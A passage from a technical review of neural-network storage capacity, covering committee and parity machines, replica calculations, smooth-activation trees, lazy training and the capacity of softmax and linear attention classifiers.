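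*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) uses the critical dimension to study double descent and grokking. In grokking, a network starts to predict new examples accurately long after it has fitted the training set. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tracks the capacity of concept manifolds as a language model reasons, whereas earlier work had analyzed static word representations.

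The number of recorded neurons limits the measurement in brains. *Noise-invariant representations of sound emerge along the canonical cortical hierarchy* calculates capacity, radius and dimension from random groups of 40 neurons, with one manifold for each sound frequency. In *Representational learning by optimization of neural manifolds in an olfactory memory network*, Hu, Temiz and colleagues (2026) trained 25 young zebrafish to expect food after one odor but not another, then imaged activity in a brain area that resembles the mammalian olfactory cortex. Training had made the manifolds of the relevant odors easier to separate from the others, and fish with a higher capacity discriminated better between the odors. This correlation does not prove that the geometry caused the behavior. The researchers found no obvious sign that activity settled into stable states as it does in Hopfield's network,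 so the area may store what the fish learned in the shapes and positions of the manifolds.

### Random labels and linear readouts

Random labels and a linear readout are modeling assumptions, and a real task may satisfy neither. A brain or a network usually has to learn one particular labeling. If the manifolds of all animals lie close together, telling animals from vehicles becomes easier, but Cohen and colleagues' theory predicts that this clustering lowers the capacity for random labels. Capacity therefore measures how well a representation supports an arbitrary task, and it need not rise with accuracy on a particular one.

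Chung and colleagues partly addressed this by allowing uneven labels, as when a classifier must pick out a few objects from many. Uneven labels raise the capacity for manifolds, as they do for points, but only if fR² is much less than 1, where f is the fraction of positive labels and R is the effective radius of the manifold when it is small. At R = 10, even 1% positive labels is too many, because fR² is then 1. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) replaces the two classes with numerical targets, such as an object's position, which the readout must match within a set tolerance.

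The theory also assumes the whole manifold is known, so it does not predict errors on new points from a manifold the classifier has only sampled. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) takes an empirical approach, using the geometry of a network's responses to familiar data as a marker of failures on unfamiliar data.

The linear readout is easier to justify at the end of an image network, because the final layer is a linear classifier. In earlier layers, a low capacity means only that a hyperplane cannot separate the classes. AlexNet's later layers compute everything from the pixels, so the pixels must contain the information that distinguishes the classes, even though their capacity is no higher than that of random points.

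## Networks with trained hidden layers

Cover's count assumes fixed feature maps, so it does not apply when training also adjusts the layers before the readout. Theorists have studied this case mostly in two simple networks, each with one layer of K hidden units and a fixed rule that combines their values into an output. Each hidden unit is a linear classifier with value +1 or −1. In the committee machine, the output is the majority value, and K is odd to avoid ties. In the parity machine, the output is the product of the values, which is −1 when an odd number of them are −1. A parity machine with two units can fit the XOR labeling of a square centered on the origin. One unit gives the sign of the first coordinate and the other the sign of the second, so opposite corners get the same product.

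Each machine has two forms. In the fully connected form, every hidden unit receives all d inputs, so there are Kd weights. In the tree form, the inputs are split into K groups of d/K, and each unit receives a different group, so there are d weights. The natural measure of load is the number of examples per trainable weight, which is n/d for a tree and n/(Kd) for a fully connected network.

### Counting tables of hidden signs

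Write the answers of a tree's hidden units to all n examples in a table with K rows and n columns. Each row is a labeling of n points in d/K dimensions, so by Cover's theorem it can take at most C(n, d/K) forms, and the whole table at most C(n, d/K)^K. Because the output rule is fixed, each table produces exactly one labeling. If the number of possible tables is exponentially smaller than 2ⁿ, the network can fit almost no random labeling. In the proportional regime, the two numbers balance at the load α that satisfies

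Kα ln(Kα) − (Kα − 1) ln(Kα − 1) = α ln 2

In a fully connected network, each row can take C(n, d) forms, and the same calculation gives the same equation for the number of examples per weight.

This limit is known as the Mitchison–Durbin bound, after *Bounds on the learning capacity of some multi-layer networks* (1989). For K = 1 it gives Cover's value of 2. For large K the equation is approximately α = log₂(eKα), where e ≈ 2.718, so the bound grows like the logarithm of K. It is about 11.6 examples per weight for 100 hidden units and about 19 for 10,000.

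The true capacity can be lower because many tables may produce the same labeling. The 1989 paper computed some small fully connected cases explicitly and found that the network could fit more than 2d examples, but substantially fewer than the bound allows.

### The committee machine with a single overlap

In the early 1990s, physicists applied Gardner's method to the tree committee machine. If all pairs of solutions have the same overlap q, the result can be explained using the pushes that Clark and Sompolinsky used for one linear classifier. Suppose an example's correct label is +1, and the other examples alone would give the K hidden units weighted sums that are independent standard normal variables. If most of these sums are positive, the example needs no push. Otherwise, the smallest sufficient push raises the negative sums closest to zero up to zero, moving just enough of them to make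 a majority. The capacity is 1 divided by the average squared length of this smallest push.

For K = 3, the majority is already right half of the time. With probability 3/8, exactly two units are wrong, and the one closer to zero must move an average squared distance of 0.363. With probability 1/8, all three are wrong, and the two closest to zero must move a total squared distance of 0.897 on average. The overall average is 0.248, which gives a capacity of 4.02.

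For large K, a committee that gets an example wrong usually falls short by about √K votes. About half of the K units are wrong, and among these many units, the √K with sums closest to zero are within about 1/√K of it. The squared changes needed to flip their signs total about √K × 1/K = 1/√K, so this capacity grows like √K. Its exact form in the large-K limit is 6√(2/π)·√K, or about 4.79√K. For 10,000 hidden units, this formula gives about 479 examples per weight, although the counting bound is only 19.

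The contradiction already appears with seven hidden units. The following table gives the number of examples per weight for tree committees.

| Hidden units K | Counting bound | Single overlap | Stojnic's sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5.42 | 4.02 | 3.43 |
| 5 | 6.43 | 5.77 | 4.03 |
| 7 | 7.05 | 7.31 | 4.39 |

The single-overlap numbers are too high to be the capacity, but Stojnic (2023) proved in *Capacity of the treelike sign perceptrons neural networks with one hidden layer* that they are valid upper bounds for every odd K. The proof uses the half of the Gaussian comparison that also holds for negative margins. For three and five hidden units, these bounds were the first improvement on the counting bound in over 30 years. *Lifted RDT based capacity analysis of the 1-hidden layer treelike sign perceptrons* (Stojnic, 2023) derives the square-root law and then strengthens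 the comparison to obtain the upper bounds in the last column, which are below the counting bound for every K. Neither paper proves a matching lower bound.

The assumption of a single overlap fails more severely for the parity machine. Changing any one hidden sign corrects a wrong output, so only the sum closest to zero has to move. With three hidden units, the assumption gives a capacity of about 10.4, nearly twice the counting bound.

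### Clusters of solutions

In the single-overlap calculation, the capacity is the load at which q reaches 1. As with binary weights, this criterion fails because the solutions form many separate pieces. Monasson and Zecchina's *Weight Space Structure and Internal Representations* describes these pieces using the tables of hidden signs, called internal representations.

Once the table of hidden-unit outputs is fixed, training each hidden unit is an ordinary linear classification problem with known labels, so the weights that produce the table form a convex region. The full set of solutions is the union of these regions over all tables that give the right network outputs. In the parity machine, the regions are disconnected, because a path between two of them would have to change a hidden unit's output for some example, which would reverse the network's output for that example. In a committee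 machine, the network's output can stay the same after such a change if the majority is larger than one vote, so neighboring regions can join.

Replica symmetry can hold even when the solution set is split into many separate regions. With three hidden units, a single overlap describes the solutions correctly up to a load of about 3.2 for the parity machine and 1.8 for the committee machine. At these loads there are exponentially many regions, so two random solutions almost certainly come from different ones. All such pairs have nearly the same overlap, so the calculation gives the right volume but does not show that the solution set is divided.

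At higher loads, the regions gather into a few large groups. Symmetry breaking here means that two solutions from the same group have a larger overlap than two from different groups, and that both kinds of pair are common. The simplest correction, called one-step symmetry breaking, uses two overlaps. For K = 3, it lowers the estimated capacity to about 5 for the parity machine and about 3 for the committee machine. *Correlations between hidden units in multilayer neural networks and replica symmetry breaking* reports a slightly higher value of 3.14 for the committee machine. Both committee values are below Stojnic's proved bound of 3.43.

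The rule that combines the hidden units' answers determines whether symmetry breaks. *Correlations between hidden units* also considers a network that outputs +1 only if all its hidden units answer +1. A positive example allows just one combination of hidden signs, and the weights that classify any given example correctly form a connected set. The paper found no symmetry breaking in this network and suggests that a single overlap describes it correctly.

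### How capacity grows with the number of hidden units

Monasson and Zecchina also used the regions to calculate the capacity of large networks. Instead of asking when the total volume vanishes, they calculated the load at which the typical number of regions falls to one. For a tree with many hidden units, the logarithm of this number, divided by d, is approximately

- ln K − α ln 2 for the parity machine,
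- ln K − π²α²/256 for the committee machine.

Setting each to zero gives the corrected growth laws:

α_c ≈ log₂ K for the parity machine, α_c ≈ (16/π)√(ln K) for the committee machine

The difference comes from how similar the solutions are. For any output rule, the number of regions averaged over random labelings is the number of possible tables divided by 2ⁿ. In the parity machine, weight vectors from different regions have zero overlap, so they classify a new example almost independently, and each example removes about half of the regions. The typical number therefore stays close to the average, and the capacity reaches the counting bound to leading order. In the committee machine, the overlap between regions is about 1 − 128/(π²α²), which is 0.87 at a load of 10, so solutions tend to fit or miss a new example together. As with the Gardner volume, a few datasets with unusually many solutions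 raise the average, and the typical number falls much faster than the average.

These laws describe growth for very large K and are poor estimates for moderate K. With 100 hidden units, log₂ K is 6.6, whereas the full formula for the parity machine, which coincides with the counting bound, gives 11.6. The full formula is also not exact for small networks. For K = 3 it gives 5.4, while one-step symmetry breaking gives 5.

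Both laws come from replica calculations. For the parity machine, the counting bound proves that the capacity cannot grow faster than log₂ K. For the committee machine, Monasson and Zecchina (1995), in *Learning and Generalization Theories of Large Committee–Machines*, tested whether small differences between the overlaps would grow, checking the two kinds of disturbance that are usually the most dangerous. The solution is stable against one and slightly unstable against the other, by an amount that shrinks like 1/K. They therefore expect the law to be exact in the limit of large K, but did not prove it.

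A fully connected committee becomes a tree when most of its weights are set to zero in the right pattern, so it can fit at least as many examples as a tree. It has K times as many weights, and its capacity is roughly K times as large. Stojnic notes that later replica calculations for the fully connected committee agree with the counting bound at large K.

### Hidden units with smooth outputs

The output of the hidden units discussed so far jumps between −1 and +1, so an arbitrarily small change in a weighted sum near zero can flip it. This is why the single-overlap capacity grows without limit. Most modern networks use activation functions without such jumps, most commonly the ReLU, which outputs the weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A small change in the weighted sum then changes the output only slightly.

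*Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks* (Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi, 2025) calculates the capacity of trees with such units. Training adjusts only the hidden weights. For ReLU units, half of the fixed output weights are +1 and half are −1, so the network does not favor either label. The dimension d goes to infinity before the number of hidden units K does, so each unit still receives many inputs.

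By the central limit theorem, the sum of many hidden outputs is approximately Gaussian, so the network resembles a single linear classifier. The equation for the volume is the same as for the perceptron, except that the overlap of two networks' outputs replaces the overlap of their weights. With a single overlap, the capacity becomes

α_c = 2 · E[φ′(z)²] / Var[φ(z)]

where φ is the activation function, φ′ its slope and z a standard normal variable. The numerator measures how strongly small changes in the weights affect the output, and the denominator measures how widely the output varies from example to example. For the ReLU, the mean squared slope is 1/2 and the variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π), which gives 2π/(π − 1), or 2.93. The ratio equals 1 for a linear function and exceeds 1 for any other. A tree of linear units therefore has a capacity of 2, like the single linear classifier to which it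 is equivalent. Squaring the weighted sum gives 4. The sign function has a jump, which acts like an infinite slope, so the formula gives no finite value.

Assuming a single overlap again overestimates the capacity. Annesi and colleagues compared three levels of approximation for four activation functions. Tanh and erf are smooth versions of the sign function, and Swish is a smooth function similar to the ReLU.

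| Activation | Single overlap is stable up to | Capacity, single overlap | Capacity, one-step | Capacity, full symmetry breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.721 | 2.934 | 2.664 | 2.650 |
| Tanh | 1.753 | 2.356 | 2.306 | 2.305 |
| Erf | 1.720 | 2.451 | 2.375 | 2.373 |
| Swish | 1.806 | 2.424 | 2.386 | 2.384 |

Full symmetry breaking uses Parisi's continuous hierarchy of groups and replaces the list of overlaps with a function q(x). At capacity, the largest value of q(x) reaches 1, but the equations in that limit are hard to solve numerically. Annesi and colleagues solved them below capacity, approximating the hierarchy by 100 levels, and extrapolated to capacity.

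The quantity they extrapolated is the reduced pressure,

p = −(1/α) ∂φ/∂κ

where φ now denotes Gardner's log-volume per dimension. The pressure measures how quickly the solutions disappear as the required margin increases. The name comes from packed spheres, where raising κ corresponds to inflating the spheres. Near capacity there is hardly any room left, and the pressure grows in proportion to 1/(α_c − α). Its inverse therefore falls along a straight line that reaches zero exactly at capacity. Annesi and colleagues fitted a line to the computed values of 1/p and read off the load where it crosses zero. Nobody has proved that the pressure diverges in this way, but their numerical solutions follow the line closely.

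*Exact capacity of the wide hidden layer treelike neural networks* (Stojnic, 2024) obtains nearly the same values by a different method, which repeats the Gaussian comparison at several levels. The first two levels reproduce the single-overlap and one-step values. The third gives 2.653 for the ReLU, 2.374 for erf and 2.306 for tanh, each within about 0.1% of the value for full symmetry breaking. For squared sums, the three levels give 4, 3.375 and 3.367. Stojnic derives the formulas from his own general duality theorem, and evaluating them takes a lot of numerical work. For trees of finite width, *Fixed width treelike neural networks capacity analysis* (2024) gives upper bounds, including 3.11 examples per weight for four ReLU units.

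Adding hidden units to a tree increases its capacity much less when the units are smooth. With sign units, the capacity grows without limit, though very slowly. With ReLU units, it levels off at 2.65, about a third more than the capacity of a single linear classifier with the same number of weights.

### Hidden weights that barely move

In a very wide, fully connected network, training can reach a perfect fit while changing each hidden weight only slightly. This is called lazy training, and it turns the problem back into a linear one. Suppose the network computes

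f(x) = Σ aⱼ φ(wⱼ·x)

with K hidden units and fixed output weights aⱼ. If training changes each wⱼ by a small vector δⱼ, the output changes by approximately

Σ aⱼ φ′(wⱼ·x) (δⱼ·x)

For a given input x, the slopes φ′(wⱼ·x) depend only on the random starting weights, so the change in the output is a linear function of the δⱼ. Its Kd fixed features are the products of each of the d inputs with each of the K slopes.

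The nonlinearity is essential. If φ were linear, all the slopes would be equal, and every hidden unit would contribute the same d features. A network with d = 100 and K = 500 would then have 50,000 weights but only 100 independent features, so by Cover's count it could fit 200 randomly labeled examples. With a smooth nonlinear φ such as tanh, random inputs give 50,000 independent features, and the linear approximation has a capacity of 100,000 examples.

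But that number allows the δⱼ to be arbitrarily large, whereas the approximation holds only if they are small. How large they must be depends on the n × n matrix of inner products between the examples' feature vectors. If its smallest eigenvalue is near zero, some labelings require very large δⱼ. Andrea Montanari and Yiqiao Zhong proved in 2020 that, for random inputs, this eigenvalue stays away from zero once Kd exceeds n by a factor that grows only like a power of log n. The network can then match any labels, including arbitrary real numbers.

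In an infinitely wide network, the inner product of two examples' features depends only on the lengths of the inputs and the angle between them. Random inputs in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so different examples have nearly unrelated features. Weak similarities can still add up over many examples, but the nonlinear part of φ gives each example its own component, which keeps every eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products positive. In a network of finite width, this matrix is a sum of K terms, one per hidden unit, each of rank at most d. It can be invertible only if Kd is at least n, and its random fluctuations around the infinite-width matrix become small when Kd is much larger than n.

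Under the same condition, the weights need to change only slightly. If the change is spread over all hidden units, each unit's weight vector changes by a fraction of order √(n/(Kd)) of its length. Multiplying the network's output by a large constant reduces this fraction further, since smaller weight changes then suffice. Finding the changes is a convex problem, so it can be solved by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

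Lazy training thus fits somewhat less than one example per weight, which is close to the best possible. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) reports that, for real-valued labels, any ReLU network that can fit every choice of labels for n examples needs a number of weights at least proportional to n. For binary labels and sign units with a fixed output rule, the counting bound limits any improvement to a logarithmic factor, however far the hidden weights move.

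### Training and labels that follow a rule

Outside the lazy regime, gradient descent may fail to find a solution that exists. Annesi and colleagues trained trees of 100 ReLU units on random labels, with 1,000 to 4,000 inputs and up to 100,000 passes through the data. The probability of success fell more abruptly as the networks grew, but the drop occurred at a load clearly below the capacity of 2.65. They leave open whether a better algorithm could close the gap. *Bounds on the learning capacity of some multi-layer networks* had already described an algorithm that greatly outperformed backpropagation, the standard gradient method, at learning random vectors.

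Unlike these models, which have a single hidden layer, practical networks usually have many, and their output weights are trained. A layer can also be as wide as the input, whereas the replica calculations let d go to infinity before K. The labels in practical problems usually follow some rule, which changes what the capacity for random labels can predict.

Monasson and Zecchina examined this last point by using a teacher tree network to label the examples for a student network of the same kind. The student can then fit every dataset perfectly, so the relevant measure is its error on new examples. They calculated this error for a student chosen at random from all networks that fit the data.

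When a large parity machine with K hidden units learns from a teacher of the same kind, its error drops suddenly at a load α of log₂ K, the capacity for random labels. Below this load, a random parity machine is about equally likely to produce any labeling, so the teacher's labels are effectively random and the student predicts no better than chance. Above it, only weights in the teacher's own region still fit the examples, and the error is about 0.62/α. With 1,024 hidden units, the error falls from 50% to about 6% at a load of about 10.

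A committee machine shows no such jump. A random committee produces only a small fraction of all labelings with appreciable probability, so the teacher's labels carry information about it from the start. When K is much larger than the load α (the number of examples per weight), the student's error falls as 1.24/α, reaching about 12% at α = 10, with no abrupt change at the random-label capacity. The error approaches the lower curve of 0.62/α only when α is comparable to K.

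## The capacity of an attention classifier

A hidden unit in the networks above applies the same weights to every input. Attention, the central operation in the transformer networks used in current language models, computes some of its weights from the input. Its input consists of several vectors, called tokens. A token usually stands for a word or part of a word in a language model, and it can stand for a patch of the picture in an image model.

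### From scores to a weighted average

Suppose an input consists of L tokens x₁, …, x_L, each a vector of d numbers. The simplest attention classifier has a trainable query vector q, readout vector w and bias b. It classifies the input in four steps.

1. It gives each token a score, the inner product q·x_k.
2. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, using the softmax function a_k = e^(βq·x_k) / (e^(βq·x₁) + … + e^(βq·x_L)).
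3. It computes the weighted average of the tokens, f = a₁x₁ + … + a_Lx_L.
4. It outputs the sign of w·f + b.

The number β controls how much more weight tokens with higher scores get. With two tokens and β = 1, scores of 2 and 0 become weights of 0.88 and 0.12. With β = 0, all tokens get the same weight.

In a transformer, trained matrices turn every token into a query, a key and a value, and the scores compare queries with keys. The simplified classifier has a single query for the whole input, and each token serves as its own key and value. According to Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, the simplified classifier computes exactly what a standard attention layer outputs for the special token that some transformers add to an input to classify it.

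### A weak signal in a few tokens

Barnfield and colleagues calculate the capacity of this classifier for a task where attention should help. Each token starts as a vector of d independent standard normal numbers. In a positive example, the signal θξ is added to R of the L tokens, where ξ is a fixed direction of length 1 and θ is the signal's strength. The signal tokens vary between examples, and no position is strongly favored. Negative examples contain only noise. The task resembles finding a lesion in a CT scan divided into patches, where the lesion may be faint, confined to a few patches and located anywhere in the scan.

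The signal is small compared with the noise. With d = 2,000, L = 2, R = 1 and θ = 2, the signal has length 2, while the noise in the whole input has length about 63. L, R and θ stay fixed as n and d grow. The load is n/d, where d is the dimension of one token, not of the whole input.

Barnfield and colleagues compare attention with two linear classifiers. The first averages the tokens with equal weights and applies a readout with d weights, which amounts to attention with q = 0. Averaging shrinks the signal to θR/L and the noise in each coordinate to a standard deviation of 1/√L. The ratio of the two is

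ρ = θR/√L

The second classifier stacks the tokens into one vector of length Ld and gives each coordinate its own weight. The signal then occupies different coordinates in different examples, so the weight vector has to respond to ξ at every position. If all positions are equally likely, the best weight vector responds equally at each, and the signal-to-noise ratio is again ρ.

If R stays fixed while L grows, the test error of both linear classifiers can approach zero only if the signal θ grows faster than √L. Barnfield and colleagues prove that for attention with the best possible query, a signal proportional to ln L is enough. At L = 10,000, √L is 100 and ln L is about 9. Their result is for the best parameters, which training still has to find from a finite dataset.

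### Setting the query with two gradient steps

Barnfield and colleagues split the training data into two parts, of n₀ and n₁ examples. They start with q, w and b at zero and take two gradient descent steps on the first part.

The first step changes only the readout and the bias. The query stays at zero because it cannot affect the output while the readout is zero. All tokens still have equal weights, so the new readout is proportional to the sum of the averaged examples, each multiplied by its label. This is Hopfield's rule applied to averaged tokens. The new readout is partly aligned with ξ. With L = 2, R = 1, θ = 2, 30% positive examples and n₀ = 2d, the cosine of the angle between them is about 0.51.

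For a positive example, the second step adds to the query the tokens whose inner product with the readout is above the example's average and subtracts those below it, in proportion to the difference. Signal tokens tend to be above average, so the query turns toward ξ. For a negative example, the signs are reversed. Its tokens contain no signal, but those above average still lean toward the readout, and hence slightly toward ξ, so the query turns away from ξ.

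If negative examples are common and the signal is weak, the query can end up pointing away from the signal. With L = 2, R = 1 and 30% positive examples, this happens for θ below about 1.6 if all examples have the same influence. A larger first step for the bias can prevent this by making the bias favor the negative label. The logistic loss on negative examples then becomes small, so they have less influence on the second step. With suitable step sizes, the cosine between the query and ξ approaches 1 as n₀/d grows, with a gap proportional to d/n₀.

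The last stage freezes the query and fits the readout and bias to the other n₁ examples. The capacity is the largest n₁/d at which a perfect fit to these n₁ examples is typically possible. The classifier need not fit the n₀ examples that determined the query.

Using separate data for the two stages keeps the query independent of the examples the readout has to fit, which makes the analysis much easier. In simulations with d = 500, reusing the same data gave about the same test error. Other experiments compared the simple classifier with three larger ones, including a network with two layers of four attention heads each. The simple classifier had the lowest test error after two passes through the data in the first stage, but the larger ones did better after 100 passes. The error curves had similar shapes. None of these experiments measured capacity.

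### Three random numbers and Gaussian noise

Once the query q is frozen, the features f are a fixed function of the input, and the readout is an ordinary linear classifier. Softmax is nonlinear, so the features are not Gaussian. The problem is still solvable because softmax depends only on the L scores, and each score depends only on its token's component along q.

Suppose we know the L scores, and therefore the weights a₁, …, a_L. The parts of the tokens perpendicular to both q and ξ are independent Gaussian vectors that have no effect on the scores. Their weighted sum is another Gaussian vector, whose standard deviation in each coordinate is √(a₁² + … + a_L²). The whole feature vector is therefore

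f = c_q q + c_ξ ξ + c_z z

where z is standard Gaussian noise perpendicular to q and ξ, and the three coefficients are random numbers that vary from example to example.

- c_z is √(a₁² + … + a_L²). It ranges from 1/√L, when all weights are equal, to 1, when one token has all the weight.
- c_ξ is θ times the total weight on the signal tokens, plus noise. In negative examples it is only noise.
- c_q is the weighted average of the tokens' noise along q, with a correction because q and ξ are not perpendicular.

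An input with thousands of coordinates thus reduces to its label, three numbers and noise that is independent of them. The table below shows how the weights affect the signal and the noise in a positive example, for two tokens and θ = 2.

| Weight on signal token | Weight on other token | Signal in the average | Noise c_z | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.88 | 0.12 | 1.76 | 0.89 | 1.98 |
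| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.79 | 1.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.63 |

Attention improves the ratio of signal to noise if it gives the signal token most of the weight. But it also gives more weight to tokens whose noise happens to resemble the signal. In a negative example with two tokens, β = 1 and q = ξ, the component of f along ξ averages about 0.36, although the tokens contain no signal. With equal weights it would average zero.

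### The three capacity formulas

Let p be the fraction of positive examples and Z a standard normal variable, and let a₊ again mean a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. The capacity of the averaging classifier is

α_c = max over s and b of (1 − s²) / {p E[(Z − b − ρs)₊²] + (1 − p) E[(Z + b)₊²]}

Here s, between 0 and 1, is the cosine of the angle between the readout and ξ, and b is the bias in units of the noise. Before noise, a positive example has a margin of b + ρs and a negative one has a margin of −b. The terms in the denominator are the average squared amounts by which the noise Z exceeds these margins. The numerator is the share of the readout's squared length that lies perpendicular to ξ, where it can correct for the noise. The best s balances the numerator against the denominator, as in the two-cluster model.

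The stacking classifier's capacity is exactly L times as large. Its weight vector can give the examples the same head starts, but it has Ld dimensions instead of d for correcting the noise.

For attention, a change of variable puts the formula of Barnfield and colleagues in this form:

1/α_c = min over b, m_q and m_ξ of E[(Z − y(b + c_q m_q + c_ξ m_ξ)/c_z)₊²]

The numbers m_q and m_ξ measure the size of the readout's components along q and ξ, relative to the length of its remaining part. The average is over Z, the label y and the three coefficients. Dividing by c_z rescales each example so that its noise has variance 1, without changing which side of the boundary it lies on. No factor of 1 − s² appears because c_q and c_ξ already include the noise along q and ξ. If q = 0, then c_z is 1/√L for every example, and the formula reduces to the one for averaging.

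This is the same kind of minimization as in Candès and Sur's threshold for logistic regression, and their argument about a random subspace and a cone explains it. After the rescaling, the noise perpendicular to q and ξ gives the random subspace, and the bias and the two leanings help define the cone.

### Checking the formulas without a signal

If θ = 0 and the two labels are equally common, the labels are independent of the inputs, so each fixed feature map must have Cover's capacity of two examples per readout weight. For averaging, ρ is zero, and the two terms in the denominator sum to (1 + b²)/2. The capacity is therefore the maximum of 2(1 − s²)/(1 + b²), which is 2 and is reached at s = b = 0.

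For attention, let A be the quantity (b + c_q m_q + c_ξ m_ξ)/c_z. Without a signal, A has the same distribution for both labels. Averaging over the labels gives

½E[(Z − A)₊²] + ½E[(Z + A)₊²] = ½(1 + E[A²])

The minimum is ½, at A = 0, so the capacity is again 2 for any query. Softmax makes the features a more complicated function of the input but does not increase their number. Stacking gives 2L examples per token dimension, or again two per readout weight.

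### A worked case with balanced classes

Suppose half of the examples are positive and ρ = √2, as with L = 2, R = 1 and θ = 2. The best bias puts the boundary halfway between the two classes, at b = −ρs/2, and the formula for averaging becomes

α_c = max over s of (1 − s²)/E[(Z − ρs/2)₊²]

This is the threshold Mignacco and colleagues proved for two Gaussian clusters, with each center at a distance m = ρ/2, or about 0.71, from the midpoint. The averaged tokens form two such clusters, one centered at the origin and the other at θRξ/L.

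The maximum is at s ≈ 0.49. There, the numerator is 0.76 and the denominator is 0.28, so the capacity is about 2.73. In 1,000 dimensions, averaging can fit about 2,730 examples and stacking about 5,470.

### The simulation

Barnfield and colleagues tested the formulas with L = 2, R = 1, θ = 2 and 30% positive examples. The query had length 1 and a cosine of 0.99 with ξ. They trained all three classifiers with d = 2,000, repeated each measurement 20 times, and recorded the load at which the training loss rose above zero. This load agreed well with the formula for every classifier. Stacking had the highest capacity, followed by attention and then averaging.

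The formulas give the following values. For attention, the calculation assumes β = 1.

| Classifier | Readout weights | Capacity n/d | Examples per readout weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | d | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Attention | d | about 3.4 | about 3.4 |
| Stacking | 2d | 6.09 | 3.04 |

Part of each capacity comes from the uneven labels. With 30% positive examples and no signal, averaging would have a capacity of 2.24. The signal raises this to 3.04, and attention raises it further by giving the signal token more weight.

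A stacking classifier for two tokens can fit twice as many examples as an averaging one only because it has twice as many readout weights, and this larger capacity does not make it better at the task. For the squared loss without a penalty, Barnfield and colleagues prove that the test errors of the two linear classifiers approach the same limit as the number of examples grows. With balanced classes and ρ = √2, the limit is 24%. Stacking approaches the limit L times more slowly, so with two tokens it needs about twice as many examples to predict as well as averaging.

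The advantage of attention over averaging depends on the signal and the query, not on the number of readout weights, which is d for both. Attention can therefore do worse than averaging if the query is poorly aligned with the signal. If q is perpendicular to ξ, the scores are unrelated to the signal, so with two tokens, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 are as likely to favor the noise token as the signal token. By the table of weights, the ratio of signal to noise is 1.90 in half of these cases and 0.63 in the other half. The average, 1.26, is less than the 1.41 that equal weights achieve every time. Uneven weights always add noise, so they help only if they favor the signal tokens.

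Barnfield and colleagues varied the alignment in the formula and kept the simulation's other settings. At small alignments, attention had a lower capacity than averaging. The test error behaves similarly. In an example with five tokens and a poorly aligned query, attention had a higher error than the linear classifiers even with unlimited data. Too few examples in the first stage or unsuitable step sizes can leave the query poorly aligned.

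Long inputs also reduce the capacity of averaging. If the signal stays in a single token with θ = 2 and 30% of the examples are positive, increasing the input from 2 to 20 tokens lowers ρ from 1.41 to 0.45 and the capacity from 3.04 to 2.31. At 20 tokens, about three quarters of the capacity's excess over 2 comes from the uneven labels.

### What remains unproved

Barnfield and colleagues prove equations for the readout's training loss and test error, but they conjecture the three capacity formulas. The formulas are still conjectures in the version published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

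One step in the derivation is heuristic. Logistic regression has no finite best fit on separable data, so the researchers look for the loads at which their equations have a solution with an infinitely long readout. They assume that a second quantity in the equations also becomes infinite, and they take the limit inside an average without proving that they can. In numerical experiments with d = 1,000, both the readout's length and the second quantity kept growing as the penalty shrank.

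The formulas are probably correct. For averaging with balanced classes, an existing theorem about two clusters gives the formula. For attention, the geometric argument seems to apply with little change, because the query is frozen and independent of the examples. The simulation also supports the formulas, although it covers only one combination of settings.

The frozen query is a more serious limitation than the missing proof. Barnfield and colleagues give no capacity for a classifier whose query and readout are optimized together. That capacity can't be lower, since training could leave the query unchanged, but their formulas don't give how much higher it would be. Cover's count does not apply to trained features, and the problem is no longer convex, so the replica calculation might require symmetry breaking, as it does for committee machines. The answer is simple only for a single token,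 because softmax always gives that token a weight of 1. The query then has no effect, and the capacity for balanced random labels is 2.

### Attention with trained weights

Several other papers analyze attention whose weights are trained on all the data, but most of them measure something other than the capacity for binary labels. Duranthon and colleagues jointly train both vectors of the simplified softmax model, with n proportional to d, to predict a number that depends on one token. They calculate the test error and find that it is consistently lower for softmax than for linear attention, which replaces the exponential with a linear function of the score. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (2025) derives the load up to which a trained attention layer can exactly match the outputs of a teacher network. This threshold differs from a capacity for random labels because the teacher's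 outputs follow a rule that the layer can represent. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) studies several attention heads at a fixed n/d, again with a squared loss.

Bocchi, Negri and colleagues (2026) calculate a storage capacity for sequences of tokens in *Generalization properties of the token perceptron*, but their model has a separate weight matrix for each position instead of attention.

The closest result is for linear attention. *In-context classification* (Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues, 2026) considers prompts with ℓ labeled points and one unlabeled point. A hidden direction determines the label probabilities and changes from prompt to prompt, so the classifier has to infer it from the labeled points. Without softmax, the query, key and value matrices affect the output almost entirely through one merged d × (d + 1) matrix, and the output is linear in its entries. Training all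 the attention weights therefore becomes logistic regression with d(d + 1) weights.

The natural load is now n/d², where n is the number of prompts. When the labels to be predicted are fair coin tosses, the threshold is 2, or about 20,000 prompts for d = 100. When the labels carry a signal, Rysmakhanov and colleagues obtain the threshold from a minimization like that of Candès and Sur. The threshold is about 2.06 if the log-odds of the labels have a standard deviation of 1 and each prompt contains 4d labeled points. A logistic model with the same signal strength and a single fixed direction has a capacity of 2.28. The increase over 2 is smaller for prompts because the labeled points give only a noisy estimate of each prompt's direction.

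The argument for this formula is informal, but the test error rose sharply close to the predicted threshold in simulations with d = 64. The calculation works even though all the attention weights are trained, because the output is linear in the merged matrix. With softmax, the output is not linear in the query, so this method does not give the capacity that Barnfield and colleagues left open.

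## Storing associations in a weight matrix

A linear attention classifier can fit a number of prompts proportional to d² because its merged matrix has about d² entries. The number of facts that a d × d weight matrix can store, such as which country each capital city belongs to, grows nearly as fast with d. Each city has a key and each country has a target, both vectors of d numbers. The matrix W multiplies a city's key, and the answer is the country whose target has the largest inner product with the result. This system is called a linear associative memory, and theorists use it as a simple model of factual recall in language models.

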